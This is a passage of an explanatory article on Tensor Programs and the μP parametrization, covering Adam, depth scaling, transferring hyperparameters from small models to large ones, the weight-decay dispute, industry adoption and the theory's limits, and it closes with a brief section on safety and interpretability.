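The zeros follow from the theory, because if training leaves the word vectors random, the answer is a random pick from the whole vocabulary. The zeros show that a kernel limit cannot describe Word2Vec at all, so beating it is only weak evidence for μP. The rise from left to right is better evidence, since the finite networks approach the μP limit from below.

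The second test used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network sees one example of each of five characters and must classify new examples of the same five, so random guessing scores 20%. Yang and Hu trained the networks with a first-order version of MAML, which searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. This test was more favorable to the kernel limits than the first, because they could still adapt their output weights to each task, but the linear one reached only 41.68%. A finite network with eight hidden neurons scored 64.54%, and wider ones approached the μP limit from below. The linear μP limit also beat the kernel limits of a ReLU network, so learned features mattered more than a nonlinearity on this task.

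### Adam and the spectral condition

*Tensor Programs IVb* shows that the dichotomy between feature learning and kernel behaviour also holds for Adam, even though Adam rescales very small gradients and so might seem to force large updates. The paper covers every optimizer that computes each weight's update from that weight's own past gradients. It adds a fourth exponent, d, and multiplies the gradients by $n^{d}$ before the optimizer processes them. Without this factor, gradients that shrink with width would eventually fall below the small constant ε that Adam adds to its denominator, and the updates would vanish.

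Every stable, nontrivial rule again gives either feature learning or a limit with fixed features. In the second case the output follows

$$f'_t=-\eta\,\mathcal K_Q(\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the vector of error signals on the data and $\mathcal K_Q$ is a fixed operator that depends on the optimizer. For SGD, $\mathcal K_Q$ is multiplication by the NTK. For Adam it is nonlinear, so doubling the errors need not double the change in the output.

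Whether a network learns features under the standard rule can depend on which of the two optimizers is used. With Adam and a learning rate of order 1/n, the features change by Θ(1), and *Tensor Programs IVb* suggests that this may have contributed to Adam's success. The features change this much because Adam moves every entry of W by about 1/n however small the gradient is, and n such changes, lined up with the input, add up to Θ(1). The paper treats 1/n as the largest stable learning rate. However, the initial output weights may require a lower rate, because they are still about 1/√n, and the output grows like √n if the change in the hidden layer lines up with their signs.

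μP for Adam avoids this with initial variances of 1, 1/n and 1/n² for input, hidden and output weights, and learning rates proportional to 1, 1/n and 1/n. These numbers differ from the ones for SGD, but the unnumbered paper on the spectral condition replaces both lists by a single requirement on the spectral norm, the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Both the weights and their updates should satisfy

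$$\|W\|_*\;\text{and}\;\|\Delta W\|_* \;=\;\Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{outputs}}{\text{inputs}}}\right).$$

A vector with Θ(1) coordinates has a length of about the square root of their number, so this is the factor by which a matrix must stretch one such vector to produce another. A hidden matrix and its updates both need a norm of Θ(1). A random matrix with entries of variance 1/n has such a norm. In the two-layer calculation above, the standard update $-\chi Vh^\top/n$ has norm of order 1/√n, because V has length about 1 and h about √n. This is too small by a factor of √n, which is why the network doesn't learn features. Under μP, the update is $-\chi Vh^\top$ with V of length 1/√n, so its norm is Θ(1).

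### Scaling depth

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, apply the same method to residual networks. They let the width go to infinity first, under μP, and then the number of blocks L. Each block computes

$$x^l=x^{l-1}+L^{-\alpha}\,\mathrm{MS}\big(\phi(W^lx^{l-1})\big),$$

where MS subtracts the mean over the neurons, and each step changes $W^l$ by an amount proportional to $L^{-\gamma}$. The mean has to go because a ReLU never gives a negative number, so that its average would pile up from block to block and swamp everything else.

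Most of the classification follows from two sums. At initialization, the $L$ blocks contribute independent random terms of size $L^{-\alpha}$, so their sum has size $L^{1/2-\alpha}$. After a training step, the changes in the blocks' contributions have size $L^{-\alpha-\gamma}$ and point in similar directions, so their sum has size $L^{1-\alpha-\gamma}$.

| Exponents | Behaviour as depth grows |
|---|---|
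| α < ½ | Activations blow up at initialization |
| α ≥ ½, α + γ < 1 | Activations or output blow up during training |
| α ≥ ½, α + γ > 1 | Training has no effect on the output |
| α + γ = 1, α > 1 | Updates grow with depth, and the inputs to φ blow up |
| α + γ = 1, ½ < α ≤ 1 | The network learns features, but nearby blocks compute almost the same thing |
| α = γ = ½ | The network learns features, and nearby blocks differ as much as possible |

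A whole segment of the line α + γ = 1 gives both stability and feature learning, so these two criteria no longer determine a single rule. Yang and colleagues choose among the remaining rules by **feature diversity**, which measures how fast the features change from block to block. Activations at two points separated by a small fraction ε of the network's depth differ by about √ε when α = ½, as two points on a random walk do, and by only about ε when α is larger. Ignoring constants, one hundredth of the blocks changes the features by a tenth when α = ½ and by a hundredth when α is larger. When α is above ½, the random initial weights of the blocks no longer matter in the limit, neighbouring blocks receive nearly the same gradients, and the network wastes parameters on blocks that are nearly copies of each other.

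**Depth-μP** is the choice α = γ = ½. With Adam, the learning rate is proportional to 1/√L. With SGD, it stays constant because the branch multiplier already scales the gradient by 1/√L. The paper proves its classification only for linear networks and gives heuristic arguments for the rest.

Its experiments agree with the theory when each block has one layer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with networks of width 256 and up to 1,024 blocks, the best learning rate under Depth-μP stayed near 0.001 from 64 blocks onwards, and deeper networks reached lower training loss. Without any depth scaling, the best rate kept changing with depth, and very deep networks did worse even at their best rate. The rule α = 1, γ = 0 also has a feature-learning limit, but its best rate shifted markedly with depth. Settings therefore do not necessarily carry over across depths when the limit learns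 features, but Yang and colleagues argue that they do when the limit is optimal.

A later paper gives part of this a more rigorous basis. In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) prove that training under Depth-μP with SGD and one-layer blocks converges to a pair of stochastic differential equations, one for the features and one for the gradients, assuming that certain covariances do not degenerate. Backpropagation complicates the analysis because it reuses each weight matrix through its transpose. During training, the resulting correction remains even at infinite width, but it adds only about 1/L² per block, compared with 1/L for the main effect of training, so its sum over L blocks vanishes as L grows. In the infinite-depth limit, one can therefore treat the initial weights in the backward pass as fresh random matrices.

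Yao and colleagues apply φ before the weight matrix, as modern transformers do, because they found that the opposite order can make activations diverge with depth. Yang and colleagues prevent this divergence by subtracting the mean. They found that networks that apply φ first performed much worse and stopped improving beyond eight blocks. Yao and colleagues saw such networks improve with depth, but they used width 128 and SGD instead of Adam, so the two experiments are hard to compare. The convergence proof does not depend on which order performs better.

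### Blocks with two or more layers

The blocks of a transformer have more than one layer, and here the classification has no satisfactory winner. Suppose that a linear block computes $W_2W_1x$. Under the 1/√L rule, training changes each matrix by an amount 1/√L as large as its initial value. Over L blocks, the terms in which only one matrix has changed add up to

$$L\cdot\frac1{\sqrt L}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt L}=1,$$

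while the terms in which both have changed add up to L · L^(−1/2) · L^(−1) = 1/√L, which vanishes. The network as a whole still learns features, but the two layers of a block no longer learn to work together. Each acts as if the other had kept its initial weights.

Yang and colleagues saw this when they varied the learning rate and the branch multiplier together. With two blocks, doubling the learning rate had about the same effect as quadrupling the multiplier, as expected if the changes in the two layers multiply. With 1,024 blocks, it had the effect of only doubling the multiplier, because the changes add instead. A scaling rule can shift the best combination of settings but cannot change how the two settings relate, so no rule for them works at all depths. Networks with two-layer blocks also did worse than networks with the same number of layers in one-layer blocks, although longer training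 helped the two-layer ones with ReLU catch up.

Using separate learning rates for the two layers does not solve the problem. To preserve the product of the two layers' changes, at least one update must be as large as the initial weights. The trained part of the block's output is then as large as the random part, and the trained parts are aligned across blocks. A multiplier larger than 1/L makes the network diverge, and one of 1/L or smaller destroys feature diversity.

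Yang and colleagues trained Megatron transformers of different depths on about 4 billion tokens of web text from Common Crawl. At the end of training, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√L, where L is the depth. Halfway through, it hardly depended on depth, and early on the deeper models were worse than the shallow ones. The branch multiplier made little difference throughout. They concluded that the 1/√L rule may be useful for transformers but is probably brittle, since even a change in training time could break it. They also concluded that measuring how the best learning rate changes with depth may be safer.

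In 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues chose the other side of this trade-off because they wanted every layer to learn in a fully nonlinear way. Their rule for transformers, CompleteP, multiplies each branch by 1/L and keeps Adam's learning rate independent of depth (α = 1 and γ = 0). The updates are then as large as the initial weights, and the terms in which both layers have changed add up to L · (1/L) = 1, so they do not vanish as depth grows. Dey and colleagues report that settings carry over between transformers of different depths. Depth-μP gives up fully nonlinear learning to preserve the differences between neighbouring blocks. The two proposals are mathematically compatible, since *Tensor Programs VI* had already shown that blocks of two or more layers cannot have both properties. The disagreement is over which property a deep transformer needs more. The poor results for α = 1 in *Tensor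 Programs VI* do not settle this, because they come from networks with one-layer blocks.

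## Tuning small models to train large ones, and how far the theory reaches

A very large model is too expensive to train dozens of times in search of its best learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* proposes to do the search on a small model instead, by a procedure called **μTransfer**:

1. Write the large model in μP.
2. Tune a much smaller version of it.
3. Copy the settings to the large model and train it once.

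### Why the best settings should stay put

The paper explains the idea with a problem that involves no network. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1, let f be a bounded continuous function, and look for the number c that minimizes

$$F_n(c)=\mathbb E\, f\big(c\,(x_1+\dots+x_n)\big).$$

The sum grows like √n, so the best c depends on n. If we instead write c = α/√n and search for α, the central limit theorem implies that the quantity inside f approaches a Gaussian with variance α², which doesn't depend on n. An α that is best for n = 100 is therefore nearly best for n = 10,000. Someone who tuned c directly and found 0.2 at n = 100 would have to know to lower it to 0.02 at n = 10,000. In the analogy, the x's are a network's initial weights, c is its learning rate, f measures its performance after training, and μP corresponds to α.

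A μP network approaches a limit, but this does not prove that the best learning rate also converges, or that it converges at widths small enough to be useful. *Tensor Programs V* relies on the analogy and on experiments for both claims. It also argues, in an appendix, that μP is the only parametrization that allows transfer across width. The standard rule with a learning rate proportional to 1/n also has a limit, but it is a kernel limit, so on this account having a limit is not enough for transfer.

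The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but its loss must still be far from its infinite-width limit, or there would be little reason to train the large one. Experiments show that such widths exist, but, as the paper acknowledges, nobody knew why the best settings should converge so much faster than the network itself.

| | Examples | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Settings one can copy | Learning rate and its schedule, momentum, initial variances, multipliers | Theory and experiment |
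| Settings one cannot copy | Dropout (randomly switching off neurons), weight decay (shrinking the weights a little at every step) | The right amount depends on the data as well as the model |
| Dimensions along which one can copy | Width | Theory and experiment |
| | Depth, batch size, sequence length, training time | Experiments on transformers only |

Copying settings from small language models to larger ones worked above certain minimum sizes, such as a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps. The best initial variance did not carry over well to deeper models. The paper claims only that settings transfer for training loss on the same data, and it warns that they may not suit another dataset. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) went beyond this claim by applying settings tuned on other data to ImageNet, a large image collection. The μP model underfitted there, apparently because its weight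 updates were too large.

### The experiments of 2022

The first experiment trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Under the standard rule, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192, and the narrow network's best rate worked very badly for the wide one. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was still best at 8,192.

Larger tests followed on translation and language models. The BLEU score in the table measures how much a translation overlaps with human ones, and higher is better.

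| Large model | Small model | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, 40M parameters | 4M | BLEU 35.33 (median) | 35.00, tuning the large model directly with the same compute |
| English–German translation, 211M | 15M | BLEU 26.34 (median) | 26.40, published settings |
| BERT-large, 350M | 13M | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731, published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 40M | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03, retrained with the original settings |

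For BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, the search tried 256 combinations of settings on the small model. This used about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once, and the settings it found were also used for the smaller BERT-base. Copying settings between models in the standard parametrization made training diverge in both translation tests and for both sizes of BERT.

The GPT-3 search used 7% as much compute as pretraining, and the resulting model was comparable to the published GPT-3 model twice its size. Yang attached "some asterisks" to this result. The retrained baseline was meant to use relative attention, which encodes the distance between words, as the μTransfer model did. By mistake, it used absolute attention, which encodes each word's position in the text. The μTransfer model also diverged so often in 16-bit arithmetic that the team trained it in 32-bit,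 while both baselines used 16-bit. Either difference could account for part of the gap. Not every score improved. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the μTransfer model got 74.7% with a few examples in its prompt, against 79.1% for the published model.

The experiment shows that settings tuned on a 40M-parameter model can work well for a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which is 168 times larger. We don't know whether they were the best settings, because nobody ran a search on the larger model.

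### Does transfer need μP?

Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, searched for the best learning rate at every model size. The main tests used 24-layer transformers of widths 128, 512 and 2,048, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters, and five learning rates, each a quarter of the one before. Under μP, the same learning rate was best at all three widths. Under the standard rule, the best rate fell by a factor of four each time the width quadrupled, which matches the theory's 1/n scaling for Adam, where n is the width. The widest standard model reached a loss of 2.738 at its own best rate and 7.247 at the narrowest model's best rate.

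Transfer worked with most of the dozen or so changes to the recipe that Lingle tried, and the largest model in the study had 10 billion parameters. It failed with trainable scale factors in the normalization layers and with the usual form of weight decay. Transfer from the narrowest model also failed with the usual attention scaling and with the Lion optimizer. Both of these failures disappeared when Lingle averaged over three random seeds, though the attention test also used 32-bit arithmetic. Some reported failures of transfer may therefore be due to noise in a very small model.

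Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, challenged the idea that μP is special. They trained tens of thousands of models, with up to 26.8 billion parameters, in every combination of four parametrizations and three optimizers. All four parametrizations allowed transfer once each type of layer had its own learning-rate exponent. Adam worked best with the standard parametrization, using a constant learning rate for the input layer and rates proportional to 1/n for the other layers.

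These are μP's exponents for Adam. The best-performing rule differs from μP only in its larger initial output weights, so the result counts only partly against the theory, though it contradicts the claim that only μP allows transfer. Everett and colleagues traced the discrepancy to Yang's assumption of **alignment**, that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs. If the updates don't line up, the largest safe learning rate is √n times as large. Measurements during training suggested that the assumption often makes the learning rate lower than necessary.

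Haas, Bordt and colleagues replied in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025). They measured alignment relative to the most that an update can stretch any vector, and found that it hardly depended on width even after 2,000 batches. They attribute the success of the standard parametrization to the loss function. Language models use cross-entropy, which first converts the outputs into probabilities. If the outputs grow without bound, the probabilities approach 0 or 1, and the gradients stay bounded.

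For SGD with a learning rate proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, Haas and colleagues proved that training under cross-entropy remains stable down to α = ½, where the hidden layers learn features at any width. With squared error, training becomes unstable once α falls below 1. Yang and Hu's conclusion that the standard parametrization leads to a kernel limit therefore holds only if the outputs must stay bounded. Haas and colleagues also found that the rule favoured by Everett's group does not give transfer on image datasets, so μP is the safer choice outside language.

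### A proof for linear networks

Hayou (2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges in a network of any depth, in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*. The proof covers networks without nonlinearities, trained on squared error by gradient descent on the whole dataset. Training updates only the L hidden matrices, not the input and output weights.

The case of one training step on one example (x, y) shows the mechanism. Under μP the initial output tends to zero, and after a step with learning rate η it tends to ηLky, where k is the average squared coordinate of x. All higher powers of η vanish as the width grows. The loss is smallest when the output equals y, so the best rate tends to

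$$\eta_\infty = \frac{1}{Lk},$$

which does not depend on width. Under the standard parametrization the best rate shrinks to zero, and under the NTK parametrization it grows without bound.

After more steps the output is a complicated polynomial in η, but the Master Theorem implies that its coefficients converge. If the limiting loss has a single lowest point, the best learning rate converges to that point. In Hayou's experiments, transfer also held for ReLU networks trained with Adam, which the proof does not cover.

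The proof leaves the puzzle about speed open. It bounds the error in the best learning rate after one step by about 1/√n, the same order as the errors that *Tensor Programs IVb* gives for the network's own averages. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) construct artificial problems in which the best settings converge but tuning a small model saves little computation. They conjecture that transfer is useful in practice because a few directions in the space of weights largely determine the best settings, and these directions are similar in small and large models. Their experiments with SGD and Adam support this conjecture, but it concerns how real networks train and does not follow from the existence of a limit.

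### The dispute over weight decay

The strongest challenge concerns weight decay, which *Tensor Programs V* had listed among the settings that cannot be copied from a small model to a large one. In the usual implementation of AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. When μP lowers η for a wider model, it also weakens the decay. *Independent* weight decay raises λ to keep ηλ constant. Several groups had found that learning rates transfer well only with the independent version.

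Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, set out to explain this by training LLaMA-type language models, in the main comparison with up to 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. They looked at relative changes:

$$\frac{\text{change in features}}{\text{features}} = \text{alignment ratio}\times\frac{\text{change in weights}}{\text{weights}}.$$

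The alignment ratio compares how well a layer's inputs line up with the latest weight update and with the weights themselves. μP makes the relative changes in the weights smaller in wider models, on the assumption that this ratio grows like the square root of the width. In the experiments, it did so only briefly before falling to about 1 at every width. From then on, the weights of wide and narrow models needed to change at the same relative rate.

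Weight decay brings this about because the shrinking and the updates eventually balance, leaving a relative change per step proportional to √(ηλ). For a model 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16, so with ordinary weight decay the relative change becomes four times too small. Independent decay helps because it keeps ηλ, and therefore the relative change, the same, which eventually cancels μP's scaling.

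On this account, μP's remaining effect is to make early steps smaller, which acts like a learning-rate warmup, the usual practice of raising the rate gradually at the start of training. Kosson and colleagues could reproduce much of the benefit without μP by using an exponential warmup, though it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A linear warmup was not enough, even when it lasted half the training run. They still regard μP with independent decay as a sound recipe. Their results may not extend to optimizers such as Muon, which control the size of a whole matrix update.

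The assumption fails because Yang's limit keeps the batch size fixed as the width n grows, whereas real batches can be much larger than the width. With one example per step, SGD changes the weights in the direction of that example's input, so the update and the input align perfectly. In a larger batch, every other example adds some interference, which dominates when the batch is much larger than n. The LLaMA runs used about a million tokens per batch, and no layer had more than 6,144 inputs.

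Haas and colleagues had reported a few months earlier that alignment remains strong, but the two groups measured it differently. Kosson's group divided by the overall size of the update, counting all its entries, while Haas's group divided by the most the update could stretch any input. An update spread over many directions can look poorly aligned by the first measure and well aligned by the second. Adam's learning rate fixes the size of the entries, so the first measure is more relevant to choosing that rate. The spectral condition concerns the second measure, so the results from Kosson's group do not refute it.

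Researchers had not agreed on a rule for weight decay by late 2026. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three published formulas that conflict with one another and with the observation that larger models benefit from more decay. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) leaves decay out because it found no significant benefit from it in runs of 2,000 steps.

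*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points to a second mismatch between the limit μP assumes and how models are scaled in practice. Developers often use a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, so the number of training steps grows like n², as the number of parameters does. μP assumes that the number of steps stays fixed. In the paper's experiments, transfer became less reliable as weight decay increased.

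### Who uses it

Developers adopted μP despite these gaps. Kosson and colleagues report that the published recipes for Cerebras-GPT (2023), MiniCPM (2024), and Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A (both 2025) use some variant of it. For the largest companies they found only hints. Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, which has OpenAI co-authors. The evidence for 2026 is indirect. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling* describes μP's learning-rate rule as generally accepted in earlier work. Such use shows that the rule is practical, but most of these recipes combine it with other choices, so there is little evidence of which part is responsible for the results.

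### How much of a "Theory of Everything"?

Yang wanted a theory of large-scale deep learning as a whole, with scaling rules as one part. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) makes the most developed case that such a theory is emerging. The 14 researchers, including Arthur Jacot, known for the neural tangent kernel, call the field *learning mechanics*. They compare it to physics, which can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. Their main evidence includes infinite-width limits, μP, exactly solvable models, and regularities observed in trained networks.

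Their list of open problems also shows how much the Tensor Programs leave unexplained:

- **Generalization.** For networks in the kernel limit, theorists can predict the error on new data accurately. But the predictions are often too pessimistic about how much data a real network needs, and for networks that learn features there are solutions only for special cases.
- **Data.** A Tensor Program takes the training examples as given. Nothing in the Master Theorem identifies what it is about language or images that makes them learnable.
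- **Scaling laws.** The test loss of large models falls as a power of their size, data and compute. No theory can reliably predict the exponents in advance. A limit of infinite width with a fixed dataset is a poor place to look for them, because such a network can fit its data perfectly.
- **What a model has learned.** Feature learning in Yang's sense says nothing about what the new features represent, and researchers have no agreed formal definition of a feature.

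Even on hyperparameters, Simon and colleagues write that the theory is asymptotic and does not fully explain how well transfer works. They tell impatient readers that major sciences took decades to develop and that "local theories" of single components are already useful.

Critics say the theory has produced little of practical use. They consider μP the one clear practical success of modern deep learning theory, but say it only keeps the magnitudes inside a network stable. They add that researchers could find it by experiment, or derive it from a toy linear network without Tensor Programs.

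The second point is largely right. A few lines of algebra on a two-layer linear network give the exponents, and the spectral condition fits on one line. The heavy mathematics shows that this shortcut still works with nonlinearities, reused matrices and Adam, and that every other stable rule of the same form is worse in a precise sense. The first point is too dismissive, because μP does more than keep magnitudes stable, which the NTK parametrization also does. It keeps every layer learning, and it led to a prediction about learning rates that Lingle and others later confirmed. Although the theory settles how fast each layer should learn, it is still far from explaining what the layers learn.

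### Safety

Yang hoped that a robust understanding of networks would also guide safety and alignment. Simon and colleagues give two reasons to expect this, both of which depend on work still to be done. Regulators need a clear description of what they regulate, and a theory of training could give a firmer basis to **mechanistic interpretability**, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Interpretability researchers commonly assume, for example, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A theory might show when training produces such directions.

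Little alignment research has so far used the infinite-width limits from Tensor Programs. The Master Theorem gives averages over the neurons of a network with random initial weights, after a fixed number of steps, but a safety auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal needs to know what that particular network learned over a very long training run.

Some of the tools could still prove useful, such as the networks Ma and colleagues built that take other networks' weights as input. Checkpoints of the largest models are rare and expensive, so a detector trained on small models and applied to large ones would be valuable if it detected a dangerous property. Ma and colleagues propose more ordinary uses, such as predicting a model's accuracy without running it, and they tested only fully connected and convolutional networks. Nobody has yet shown that the method can find a safety problem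 in a language model.
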